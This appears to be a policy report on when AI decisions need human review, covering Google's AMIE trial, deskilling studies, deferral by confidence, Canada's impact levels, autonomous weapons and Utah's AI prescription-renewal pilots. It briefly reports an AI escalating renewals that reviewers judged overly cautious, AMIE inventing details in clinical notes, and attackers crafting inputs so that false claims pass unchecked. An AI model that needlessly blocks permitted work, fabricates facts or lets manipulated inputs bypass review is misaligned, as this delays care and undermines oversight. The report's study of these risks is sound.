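Vedadi and colleagues at Google tested a full workflow in which an AI interviews patients and a physician decides what to tell them. Their system, guardrailed AMIE, adapts AMIE, an AI that Google had built earlier for diagnostic conversations. It asks about symptoms and medical history by text, but may not offer an individual diagnosis or treatment. A separate AI component screens each message for such advice before the patient sees it. The system then writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician later reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

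Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario was run with AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers, 20 in each group, were banned from giving advice, as AMIE was. Twenty physicians with more experience supervised all the consultations without knowing who had conducted them, and 19 others rated the results.

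| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI rater | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Patient message accepted by the supervisor, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

The supervisors' edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in only about four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. When early-career physicians wrote the notes, the edits improved diagnostic quality in about 12. The difference may be partly regression to the mean, since a very good note has more room to get worse than to get better. The diagnostic ratings also didn't capture all the useful work the supervisors did. They consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up, and their edits improved its recommendations for follow-up.

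The design met some of the conditions for effective oversight better than others. Supervisors could read the transcript and refuse to send the message, but in interviews they said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient. They also saw AMIE's diagnosis without first having to record their own. Reading its long notes took considerable effort. Supervision still took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation, although that figure comes from a comparison with an earlier study.

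The human interviewers had no training in this unusual way of working, so the results don't show that AMIE takes histories better than clinicians do in normal practice. Actors typing scripted symptoms are also easier to study than real patients. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the research. Because the researchers didn't plant dangerous errors in AMIE's notes, we can't tell how many of them the supervisors would have caught.

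### Losing the skill to check

Even a well-designed job can erode the skill it depends on. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. The operator can't check each step in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. As the EDPS quotes her, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." Operators are also left with the tasks designers couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest, and get less of the routine practice that would prepare them for those tasks.

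A physician who used to handle 40 prescription renewals a day might now see only the four that the AI can't handle, for patients with failing kidneys who take nine other drugs. She no longer sees the ordinary cases that taught her what normal looks like. The EDPS cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as a case where pilots relied on automation and weren't adequately prepared to fly manually when it failed.

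A 2025 study of colonoscopy seemed to measure this loss directly. Doctors use colonoscopy to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can highlight suspected ones on the screen. Sánchez reports that the study covered 19 endoscopists and 1,443 procedures. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards, a relative drop of about a fifth.

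The study compared two periods, so something other than lost skill could have caused the drop. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The doctors may also have chosen to use AI for certain patients, which would change the mix of patients examined without it. A comparison group of doctors who had never used AI would have helped separate these explanations. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs further testing, which seems fair.

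A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of using AI. The outcome measured was the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
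| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. An apparent gain remained afterwards, but it largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each procedure (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The trial therefore found no clear sign that the doctors had gained or lost skill.

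This weakens the case for rapid deskilling but doesn't refute the earlier study. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the periods before and after AI was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the drop reported in 2025. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Detecting polyps of at least 5 mm also isn't the same measure as detecting adenomas of any size, which include small ones that are easier to miss.

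Ghanem recommends scheduling regular practice without AI and measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch unaided. Neither colonoscopy study tested this. Such practice and testing could plausibly preserve reviewers' ability to recognise a wrong answer and to take over when the system fails, and would show early if either ability was declining. The practice should include routine cases, because reviewers need to know what normal cases look like to notice abnormal ones.

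Practising without the AI on real patients could deprive them of its help, which in Norway mattered most when the doctor was inexperienced. People who read files or images can avoid this by practising on old cases with known answers. They can also practise by judging each new case before seeing the AI's answer, so that the patient still benefits from both opinions. This is harder in colonoscopy, where the software helps during the examination. A doctor who turned it off for practice would have to examine the patient again to check what she had missed.

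## Which decisions can be handed over, and where should the line be drawn?

Good review takes time, and so does keeping reviewers in practice, so an office that reviews everything is likely to review much of it badly. It can do better by choosing which decisions a person needs to review. The choice depends mainly on how much harm an error does, whether anyone can undo it, whether someone will notice it in time, whether there is an agreed right answer, and whether the person affected has a claim to a human judgement.

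### Five questions about a decision

An error in one direction often does more harm than an error in the other. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner can kill a patient, while a needless appointment only takes up a patient's morning. The clinic could therefore let the system call patients in without approval but still have a physician sign every renewal of a dangerous drug.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion for automating security work, because errors do less harm when they can be undone. If software wrongly blocks a network address for an hour, for example, the harm is limited because the block expires by itself. But a decision can be reversible for one party and not for another. A benefits office may consider an overpayment reversible because the law lets it reclaim the money, even though the family has already spent it on rent.

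Being able to undo an error helps only if somebody notices it soon enough. A pharmacist may call the clinic the same day about an impossible dose, but a cancer missed on a scan can take two years to appear. Legal citations involve both kinds of error. Software can check whether a cited case exists before the brief reaches the court, but it can't reliably tell whether the case supports the argument. A law firm could automate the first check and have a lawyer read the case. Ghanem also asks whether the check is independent of the system that made the decision, and trusts fixed tests and mathematical proofs more than a second AI.

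Some decisions have no agreed right answer. Two competent officials will calculate the same benefit for a claimant with a given income and three children, but they may disagree about whether she made reasonable efforts to find work. On that second question, the office can't measure the AI's error rate, only how often the AI agrees with a particular official. Automating the decision would apply one reading of "reasonable efforts" to everyone. That might be fairer than letting the outcome depend on which official a claimant happens to get, but it is a policy choice that someone should make openly.

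The last question is whether the person affected has a claim to a human judgement. Suppose software made fewer mistakes than judges in deciding when to take children away from their parents. Many parents would still feel wronged if no person had heard them, even if the decision was right. Hardly anyone would feel that way about software that corrects a postcode. So a rough test is whether someone could fairly complain that a machine had decided their case, even correctly. Better technology can change the answers to the other questions, but greater accuracy wouldn't remove this complaint.

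Ghanem's own criteria also include how quickly someone must act and whether an adversary can tamper with the system's inputs. He combines them into a rule:

- Full autonomy is for actions that people can undo quickly, that do little harm, that an independent check covers and that are hard to manipulate, such as sorting duplicate security alerts.
- Actions that miss one of these conditions can run within preset limits while a person watches. So can actions that are too urgent for review, if they are reversible or have an independent check.
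- Serious or irreversible actions need approval first, if there is time for it.
- If there is no independent check, and the harm is high or manipulation is likely, the system only advises.

If an action falls outside the preset limits and can't wait for approval, the system can't take it. People also keep certain decisions at every level of autonomy, including whether to change the system's purpose, widen its limits, replace the model or switch off a safeguard. This seems sensible, because a system that could make those decisions could remove every other restriction.

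The framework is untested, and the organisation using it has to decide what counts as "high" or "low". It also doesn't account for whether anyone is entitled to have a human make the decision. That would matter in a court or a benefits office, though it hardly matters for a decision about a network address.

### What a review is worth

When errors have a rough price, an office can compare the cost of a review with what the review saves. Let p be the AI's chance of error in a case, q the chance of error after review, L the loss from an error and c the cost of the review. The office should automate if

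(p − q)L < c

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average. Suppose an error costs €2,000 and a review costs €10. A review is then worth its cost only if it lowers the chance of error by more than 10 ÷ 2,000, or 0.5 percentage points.

If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases and a weak reviewer brings that down to 0.8%, each review saves €4 on average, which is less than the review costs, so the office should automate. A good reviewer who brings it down to 0.2% saves €16 per case, so the office should keep the reviewer. The same AI can therefore be ready to work alone in one office and not in another. But this means an office could make the case for automation by neglecting its reviewers, so a fairer comparison uses the best review the office could reasonably provide. If better working conditions turned the weak reviewer into a good one but raised the cost of a review to €15, review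 would still be worth it.

A reviewer can also add more errors than she removes, like the one who turned 20 wrong decisions into about 39. Then p − q is negative, so the rule favours automation however large the loss, at least if all errors are equally bad.

L is smaller when an error can be reversed and when it is caught early. Suppose a wrongly refused claim costs a family €2,000 if nobody notices, but €100 if the office corrects it within days. If the office corrects 90% of these errors in time, the average loss is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 2,000, or €290. A review would then have to lower the error rate by about 3.4 points to be worth €10, which is impossible if the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases. An office that wants to automate may therefore gain as much from improving how it corrects errors as from buying a better model.

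The rule can also mislead because the office pays for the review while the family bears most of the loss. If the office counts only the €50 in paperwork that a wrong refusal costs it, it will stop reviewing unless review lowers the error rate by 20 percentage points. The rule also treats each error separately. One wrong refusal is easy to put right, but 2,000 on the same day could overwhelm the appeals staff and raise the loss from each. Nobody has a convincing way to put a monetary value on being heard by a person.

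### Passing on the uncertain cases

An average error rate can hide large differences between cases. Suppose the clinic's system handles 10,000 renewals. It is 99.9% confident about 9,000 of them and 91% confident about the other 1,000. If these figures are accurate, it will make about 9 errors in the first group and 90 in the second, or about 1% overall. The clinic could have the physician check only the 1,000 uncertain cases. This is called deferral, a form of escalation in which the system passes a case to a person when its own confidence is low.

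The table uses the same costs as before, and assumes that the physician leaves 0.2% of the decisions she checks wrong.

| Arrangement | Errors left | Loss from errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 99 | €198,000 | €0 | €198,000 |
| Review of everything | 20 | €40,000 | €100,000 | €140,000 |
| Review of the 1,000 uncertain cases | 11 | €22,000 | €10,000 | €32,000 |
| The same, if the AI is wrong in 1% of the cases it is confident about | 92 | €184,000 | €10,000 | €194,000 |

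If the confidence figures are right, deferral takes less of the physician's time than reviewing everything and is more accurate, because the physician no longer overturns correct decisions in the easy cases. If the figures are wrong, as in the last row, 90 errors go through in cases nobody examines, and reviewing everything would have been better.

Deferral therefore depends on calibration, which is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. In 2017, Chuan Guo and colleagues showed that modern neural networks were often overconfident and that a simple adjustment, fitted on cases with known answers, largely corrected this.

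Calibration isn't enough to make deferral work. A system that is wrong in 1% of cases could report 99% confidence every time, which would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which cases to check. A system can also be calibrated on average but too confident about self-employed claimants and not confident enough about everyone else.

Language models complicate this further, because a confident tone doesn't measure how likely an answer is to be correct. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's confidence on a multiple-choice test was well calibrated before the last stage of training and less so afterwards. Zabolotnii and colleagues cite research in which patients and clinicians overrated confident, well-phrased answers, even when the answers weren't accurate or safe enough.

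The simplest way to defer is to set a threshold. With the costs above and a reviewer whose error rate is 0.2%, the clinic should send the reviewer any case the AI has more than a 0.7% chance of getting wrong. A more ambitious method also learns from the reviewers' past decisions, and sends them a case when they are more likely than the AI to get it right. CoDoC, which Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, learned this way when to rely on an AI's reading of a scan and when to leave it to clinicians. On British breast-screening data, it produced 25% fewer false positives than ordinary double reading and missed no more cancers. The test used past scans, so it doesn't show how clinicians would behave if they received only the difficult ones.

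Zabolotnii and colleagues would put more AI between the first model and the physician. Cheap models would sort the cases, mid-range models would screen them, and the most capable model would judge the doubtful ones. A physician would see only what was still unresolved or especially risky. This should spare physicians many false alarms, but every extra layer also settles cases that no person sees. The layers may also make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites a study in which different language models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable.

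As with other forms of escalation, mistakes the system makes with high confidence go through unless staff also check some of the high-confidence cases. Someone who can tamper with the inputs may also cause these mistakes on purpose, for example by learning which wording makes a false claim look routine.

Calibration can also fail when the cases change. Ghanem describes a model for finding security flaws in code that scored 68% on a common benchmark, using a measure that combines missed flaws with false alarms. The score fell to about 3% after researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples. In another study he cites, trivial renaming in the code changed GPT-4's verdict in about one case in six. These results concern accuracy, but a confidence score fitted to one set of cases can go wrong on another for the same reasons.

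Sharma and Pursiainen make a similar point about power grids and transport. AI copes with the kinds of variation in its training data, but a crisis may involve a chain of failures nobody has seen before. They would have people take over the strategic choices in such a crisis, because routine data is of little help. A deployer shouldn't rely on the system to detect unfamiliar conditions, but can set rules that don't depend on the AI's confidence, such as sending every claim to an official for a month after the benefit law changes.

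### Drawing the line by category

A government can't calculate p and q for every decision its departments might automate, so its rules usually sort decisions by type. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making does this for federal departments. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive also covers systems that only assist an official.

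Before a Government of Canada department puts a system into use, it must complete and publish an impact assessment. The current version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The score places the project in one of four impact levels.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Likely impact | How long it lasts | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
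| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Reversible and brief | The system alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Probably reversible, short-term | The system alone |
| III | 51–75% | High | Hard to reverse, ongoing | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Irreversible, perpetual | A person makes the final decision |

The last two columns follow the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The government amended the directive in June 2025, mainly to strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The 2026 version of the assessment keeps the four levels, and higher levels still require more human involvement.

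The boundary between Levels II and III matters most, because from Level III up the system may no longer decide alone. A project's level depends on a sum of points. Questions about data can add up to 55 of the 169 risk points, questions about impact up to 52, and the question about the type of decision up to 8. A project with the maximum for impact and type of decision, and nothing elsewhere, would score 60 points, or 36%, and reach only Level II. A real project would almost certainly score points elsewhere too, but the example shows that a sum allows low risk in one area to offset severe harm in another. Ghanem's rule mostly avoids this by making each condition count separately.

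Precautions can also move a project across the boundary. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for risk-reducing measures gets 15% off its risk score. For a project with 90 risk points, this would lower the score from 53% to 45% and move the project from Level III to Level II, so a person would no longer need to make the final decision. The reduction is reasonable if the measures make errors rarer or easier to correct. But departments can also earn some of the points by consulting people and protecting privacy, and these measures don't make an irreversible decision reversible.

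Fixed categories still have a practical advantage over the cost rule. A department with a growing backlog can persuade itself that its reviewers add little, but it can't change a published level without completing a new assessment. It must also update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change.

The main weakness is that a level applies to a whole project, which may contain both easy and difficult decisions. Granting and refusing a benefit are parts of the same project, but a wrong refusal usually harms the family more than a wrong approval. Similarly, in software testing, Ghanem would let an AI attack an isolated copy of a system within set limits, but require approval before it attacks the live one. Utah's prescription pilots also draw a line within a project, by excluding certain drugs.

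### Weapons that choose their own targets

Some people want to reserve certain decisions for humans, however well an AI system scores. Among these decisions, governments have argued most about the use of lethal force. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets using sensor data and a stored description of what to attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activated it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

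The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects to autonomous weapons on practical and moral grounds. It argues that their effects are hard to predict and limit, which makes it difficult to comply with the rules that protect civilians, and that an algorithm shouldn't determine who lives and who dies. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, said of the moral objection, "That's not something that you can fix with better technology", as KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reports.

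The ICRC's proposals reflect both grounds. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Better engineering could make a weapon predictable enough to avoid the first ban, but a weapon that directly targets people would still be banned.

States have adopted neither ban. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two years developing an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. The participating states left open whether it would be binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and in a General Assembly committee the month before the conference, 163 states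 had called for negotiations.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published in a newsletter by the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the text became weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so any state can veto a decision, and Russia reportedly rejected the word "negotiate". By 3:30 on the last morning, the draft said "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. KPBS reports that the United States had proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding agreement remains possible. For now, the general laws of war apply to these weapons, and no protocol to the convention requires a person to approve each strike.

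### Could a more accurate machine wrong fewer people?

Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons can reply that it might lead to more deaths. Soldiers get tired and frightened. Suppose they mistake civilians for fighters in 3% of strikes and an autonomous weapon does so in only 1%. Requiring soldiers to make the decision would then kill more civilians for the sake of a principle.

Those rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain because attackers often can't establish whom they killed, and an enemy will try to look like something the weapon was not trained to recognise. Greater accuracy per strike might not mean fewer deaths. If cheap autonomous weapons led an army to make 500 strikes instead of 100, then at those rates it would hit civilians by mistake in five strikes instead of three.

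Even if evidence removed these doubts, the moral disagreement would remain. Supporters of a ban would have to accept that some civilians would die because of it, and opponents would have to accept that a weapon may kill someone without any person having judged that particular killing to be right. A commander who launches a weapon without knowing whom it will strike has judged only a type of target. Opponents could point out that this is still a judgement, but the moral objection is that it isn't enough. More data on accuracy can show how many more civilians would die under a ban, but not whether the principle justifies those deaths.

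The argument from accuracy is much weaker for nuclear launch. No state has ever launched nuclear weapons in response to a warning of attack, so there is no record for estimating how often a system would be wrong. A mistake would be irreversible and could kill millions. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five approaching American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov reasoned partly that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, which he knew independently of the warning system. One good judgement doesn't prove that officers are reliable, but an automatic launch system would have left no opportunity for it.

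The argument for automating nuclear launch decisions is speed, since leaders may have only minutes to respond before missiles arrive. A country can reduce that time pressure by keeping weapons that would survive a first strike, such as those on submarines, so that it can wait for a human decision before retaliating. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though their statement is not a treaty.

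Leaving criminal sentencing to humans is harder to defend on grounds of accuracy, because most judges in the American bail study did worse than an algorithm. But those judges only had to predict missed court dates and new arrests, which researchers could measure. A sentence also reflects blame, deterrence, the prospect of reform and sometimes mercy, and people disagree about how much each should count. Past cases record the sentences judges gave, whether or not they were right, so a system trained on them would learn the judges' unfair patterns too.

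Treating similar cases alike would be a real benefit of automation, since a defendant before a human judge may get a longer sentence because of who is on duty. But a court can get some of that consistency from guidelines that a judge may depart from with reasons. Supporters of automation can also doubt that being heard means much in a five-minute hearing, but that is a good reason to make hearings longer. The EU AI Act's preamble similarly states that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain human.

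Courts can still automate parts of sentencing. For example, software can calculate how many days a prisoner has already served, because there is a right answer and a clerk can check it. A mistake could keep someone in prison too long, and the severity of that harm is a reason to use software if it makes fewer mistakes than clerks.

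## How have supervised AI systems been moved towards independence?

Once an organisation has chosen a decision for an AI system to make alone, it still has to move from checking every case to checking few. Utah has published an unusually detailed plan for doing this. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions, at first with a physician approving each renewal and later without. An English law firm, driverless car companies in California and a European maker of X-ray software have taken other routes. The approaches differ most in the evidence required before people check a system less, and in who judges that evidence.

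### What Doctronic's AI may renew

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals renew a prescription. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule like this for one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. The aim is to find out whether the rule should change. Doctronic's terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which is the signed text despite its heading.

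The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug and it is on an attached list of 192 entries. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Many entries on the list are vitamins or common treatments for high blood pressure, asthma and allergies. But the list also includes antidepressants, birth control pills and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for which a wrong renewal could do much more harm.

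The state later took two drugs, flecainide and butalbital, off the list, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Flecainide treats abnormal heart rhythms but can also cause dangerous ones. Butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets, can cause dependence.

A patient who wants a renewal creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph, checks that the name matches the patient's, and looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an American network for electronic prescriptions. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and the blood tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves the renewal.

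The system must pass a case to a physician if Surescripts shows a different dose, if the information conflicts, if the case is too complex, or if the drug may be causing a complication. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI. But if the software can't read a patient's label, the patient gets only a technical support address, not a referral to a physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

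Much of this information comes from the patient. A physician in the patient's usual clinic could look up last month's kidney results, whereas the AI has to ask whether the patient had the test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, lists "improved" requirements on records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

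### The three phases of review

Under the signed agreement, physicians check every AI-generated renewal decision for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they still review every decision, but only afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter, and examine the system's performance and patients' outcomes once a year.

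In phase two, the AI starts sending renewals to pharmacies without approval, but the amount of checking doesn't fall until phase three. Separating these steps makes sense because, although a bad renewal in phase two can reach a patient, a physician will look at it and may be able to warn the patient in time.

Two press accounts describe review rules that the agreement as originally signed doesn't contain. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January 2026 that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported in August that the company would check a 10% sample in phase two. The state has since amended the agreement, and each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, according to the Utah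 Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office's list of changes doesn't include a 10% sample, so phase two still appears to require retrospective review of every decision.

The amendment closes a serious gap in the original rule, which could have let the AI renew blood thinners without pre-issue review after physicians had checked its renewals for 250 patients who mostly took blood-pressure tablets. The attached list sorts drugs into nine classes. If the new groups match these classes, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions, including 250 for blood thinners, before the AI can renew everything on the list without pre-issue review. A class that patients rarely request could stay under that review for a long time.

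The groups are still broad. Before the state removed flecainide, it was in the same class as amlodipine, a common blood-pressure tablet. A group could therefore still advance based on results for its most common and easiest drugs.

After Doctronic reaches 250, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy still has to approve the move to phase two. The agreement requires Doctronic to report how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy without technical trouble. In phase two, Doctronic also has to report how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. Patient satisfaction surveys are added in phase three. The office says its pilots ordinarily have to meet a numeric agreement rate and can't advance if they miss a benchmark. But the agreement sets no pass mark for any of Doctronic's measures, so an outsider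 can't tell from it what would count as missing one.

### The first five months

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals with Doctronic began in December 2025, and the Utah Department of Commerce announced it on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic's physicians had disagreed with the AI in some cases, but the company rated none of those cases above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence that the pilot was benefiting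 anyone.

Utah then released the pilot's first five months of results, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare reported.

| | AI recommended renewal | AI escalated the request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 72% | 28% |
| First reviewer agreed | 91% | 69% |
| First or second reviewer agreed | 97% | Not reported |
| Reason for disagreement | The reviewer wanted more information | The reviewer thought the AI overly cautious |

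These figures mean that the first reviewer agreed with the AI on about 85% of all requests (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). About 9% of all requests were escalations that the reviewer considered unnecessary, and these might delay a patient's tablets. Another 6% or so were renewals that the reviewer wasn't ready to approve, some of which could have been dangerous.

The 97% agreement rate may be too high, because second reviews could raise it but not lower it. A second physician looked at a recommended renewal only if the first had asked for more information, and in most of these cases the second thought the request unnecessary. If second physicians had also looked at renewals that the first had approved, they would probably have questioned some of those too. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests that much of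 the disagreement reflects ordinary differences between doctors.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, as Fierce Healthcare points out, and the state has since started an independent review. The company has a financial interest in the result. It charged $4 per renewal when the pilot started. If a physician spent six minutes on each request, the fees would bring in $40 an hour, far less than an American physician costs. The business probably can't pay for itself until phase three, when most of the reviewing stops. This is a good reason for someone else to check the physicians' work, though it doesn't show that they were lenient. They objected to 9% of the recommended renewals, which suggests that they weren't simply signing everything.

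The reviewers also judged each renewal using the information the AI had gathered, so a drug the AI failed to find wouldn't show up as a disagreement.

The company could use the results to make the AI less cautious. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would help patients whose tablets were needlessly delayed. But the results so far would then come from a more cautious system than the one the state was being asked to release, so physicians should review the newly approved kinds of request before they count towards release.

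In August 2026 the pilot was still in phase one. Co-founder Matt Pavelle said there were still "doctors in the loop", although the AI did all the work. Every renewal up to that point was therefore an assisted decision, even though Becker's Hospital Review had reported in January that the AI was renewing prescriptions "without physician involvement". According to the office's FAQ in late October, the move to phase two still needed the office's approval. The agreement's first term also ended that month, and the pilot can continue only if the office extends it.

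The slow pace may have helped the pilot avoid suspension. The Medical Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended in April, objecting that refills need a physician's judgement. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) kept it running because a physician was still reviewing every refill.

### Legion Health and a numerical pass mark

Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, a psychiatric care provider, is much narrower and sets stricter conditions. The AI may renew only maintenance drugs such as common antidepressants, for stable patients who already take them. It may not renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. According to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the system must pass a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. Doctronic's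 agreement also allows its AI to renew antidepressants, but describes the triggers for escalation only in general terms.

At Legion, a physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes out. Physicians must agree with the AI in more than 98% of these requests, which allows at most four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 requests after the prescription goes out, and must agree in more than 99%, which allows at most nine disagreements. Legion then moves to random monthly samples.

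Doctronic would have failed on these terms in its first five months. An agreement rate of 91% means about 22 disagreements in 250 recommended renewals, and even 97% means seven or eight. The comparison is rough, because Doctronic's AI handles a much wider range of drugs and the two companies may count disagreements differently. But it shows how much meeting a release condition depends on how agreement is defined. Doctronic could report an agreement rate of 85%, 91% or 97% for the same five months, depending on whether escalations count and whose opinion settles a disagreement.

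A published pass mark makes it harder for a company or a regulator to decide afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough. If the reviewers work for the company, it also gives them a reason to withhold objections, since a physician who has already disagreed four times would know that one more objection blocks the release. A company could also reach the pass mark by having its AI accept only the simplest requests and escalate the rest. That would be safe, but it would save little work, and the release would need to be limited to the same kind of requests. No pass mark solves the separate problem of how much 250 cases can show about rare errors.

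### What Utah added in October 2026

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots. In one, August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults, much as Doctronic does. It will renew only drugs on a list of about 148 (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The other two pilots go beyond renewals.

Nolla Health's AI may diagnose mild to moderate acne and write the first prescription for it, choosing from creams and other skin treatments Utah has approved in advance. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians will review its work in three stages. Expect Fitness will use AI to plan physical therapy for women with pelvic floor problems, for example after childbirth. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (Holland & Knight, 2026) explains that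 the software assigns a diagnosis based on a questionnaire and drafts home exercises, and that physical therapists review the plans in the initial phase.

In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), the office's director, Zach Boyd, defended the choice of acne by saying that it is a very common condition with comparatively low risk. That fits the principle of starting where errors do little harm. Still, a first prescription is a harder decision than a renewal, because with a renewal a clinician has already made the diagnosis and the patient has already taken the drug without serious harm. An AI that diagnoses acne has neither safeguard, and it may mistake another skin condition for acne.

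The state also signed agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, which will test AI tools and report their findings. Outside evaluators will vet new proposals. According to KPCW, an Intermountain executive said at the announcement that up to 40% of today's providers will have retired by 2035, which partly explains the urgency.

Utah therefore gave AI harder tasks before its first pilot was known to have left phase one. This does little immediate harm if clinicians approve each prescription or plan. But the state designed the new pilots without knowing how well its first system works when nobody approves renewals in advance. For example, it didn't know how often pharmacists would intervene or how quickly a retrospective review would lead to a call to the patient.

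Utah is also drafting a permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a 24 November draft that sorts clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an affirmative decision. A "directive" system can act first and have a provider review the case later, if it follows a written, approved protocol. An "integrated autonomous" system can make diagnoses, give treatment or write prescriptions without meaningful review. The draft defines meaningful review as a provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient.

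Doctronic's renewals seem to be assistive in phase one and directive in phase two. In phase three, no clinician would look at most of them, so they might count as integrated autonomous, although the company would still audit a sample. The draft has no bill number yet, and the office says it is "not set in stone".

### Small debts in England

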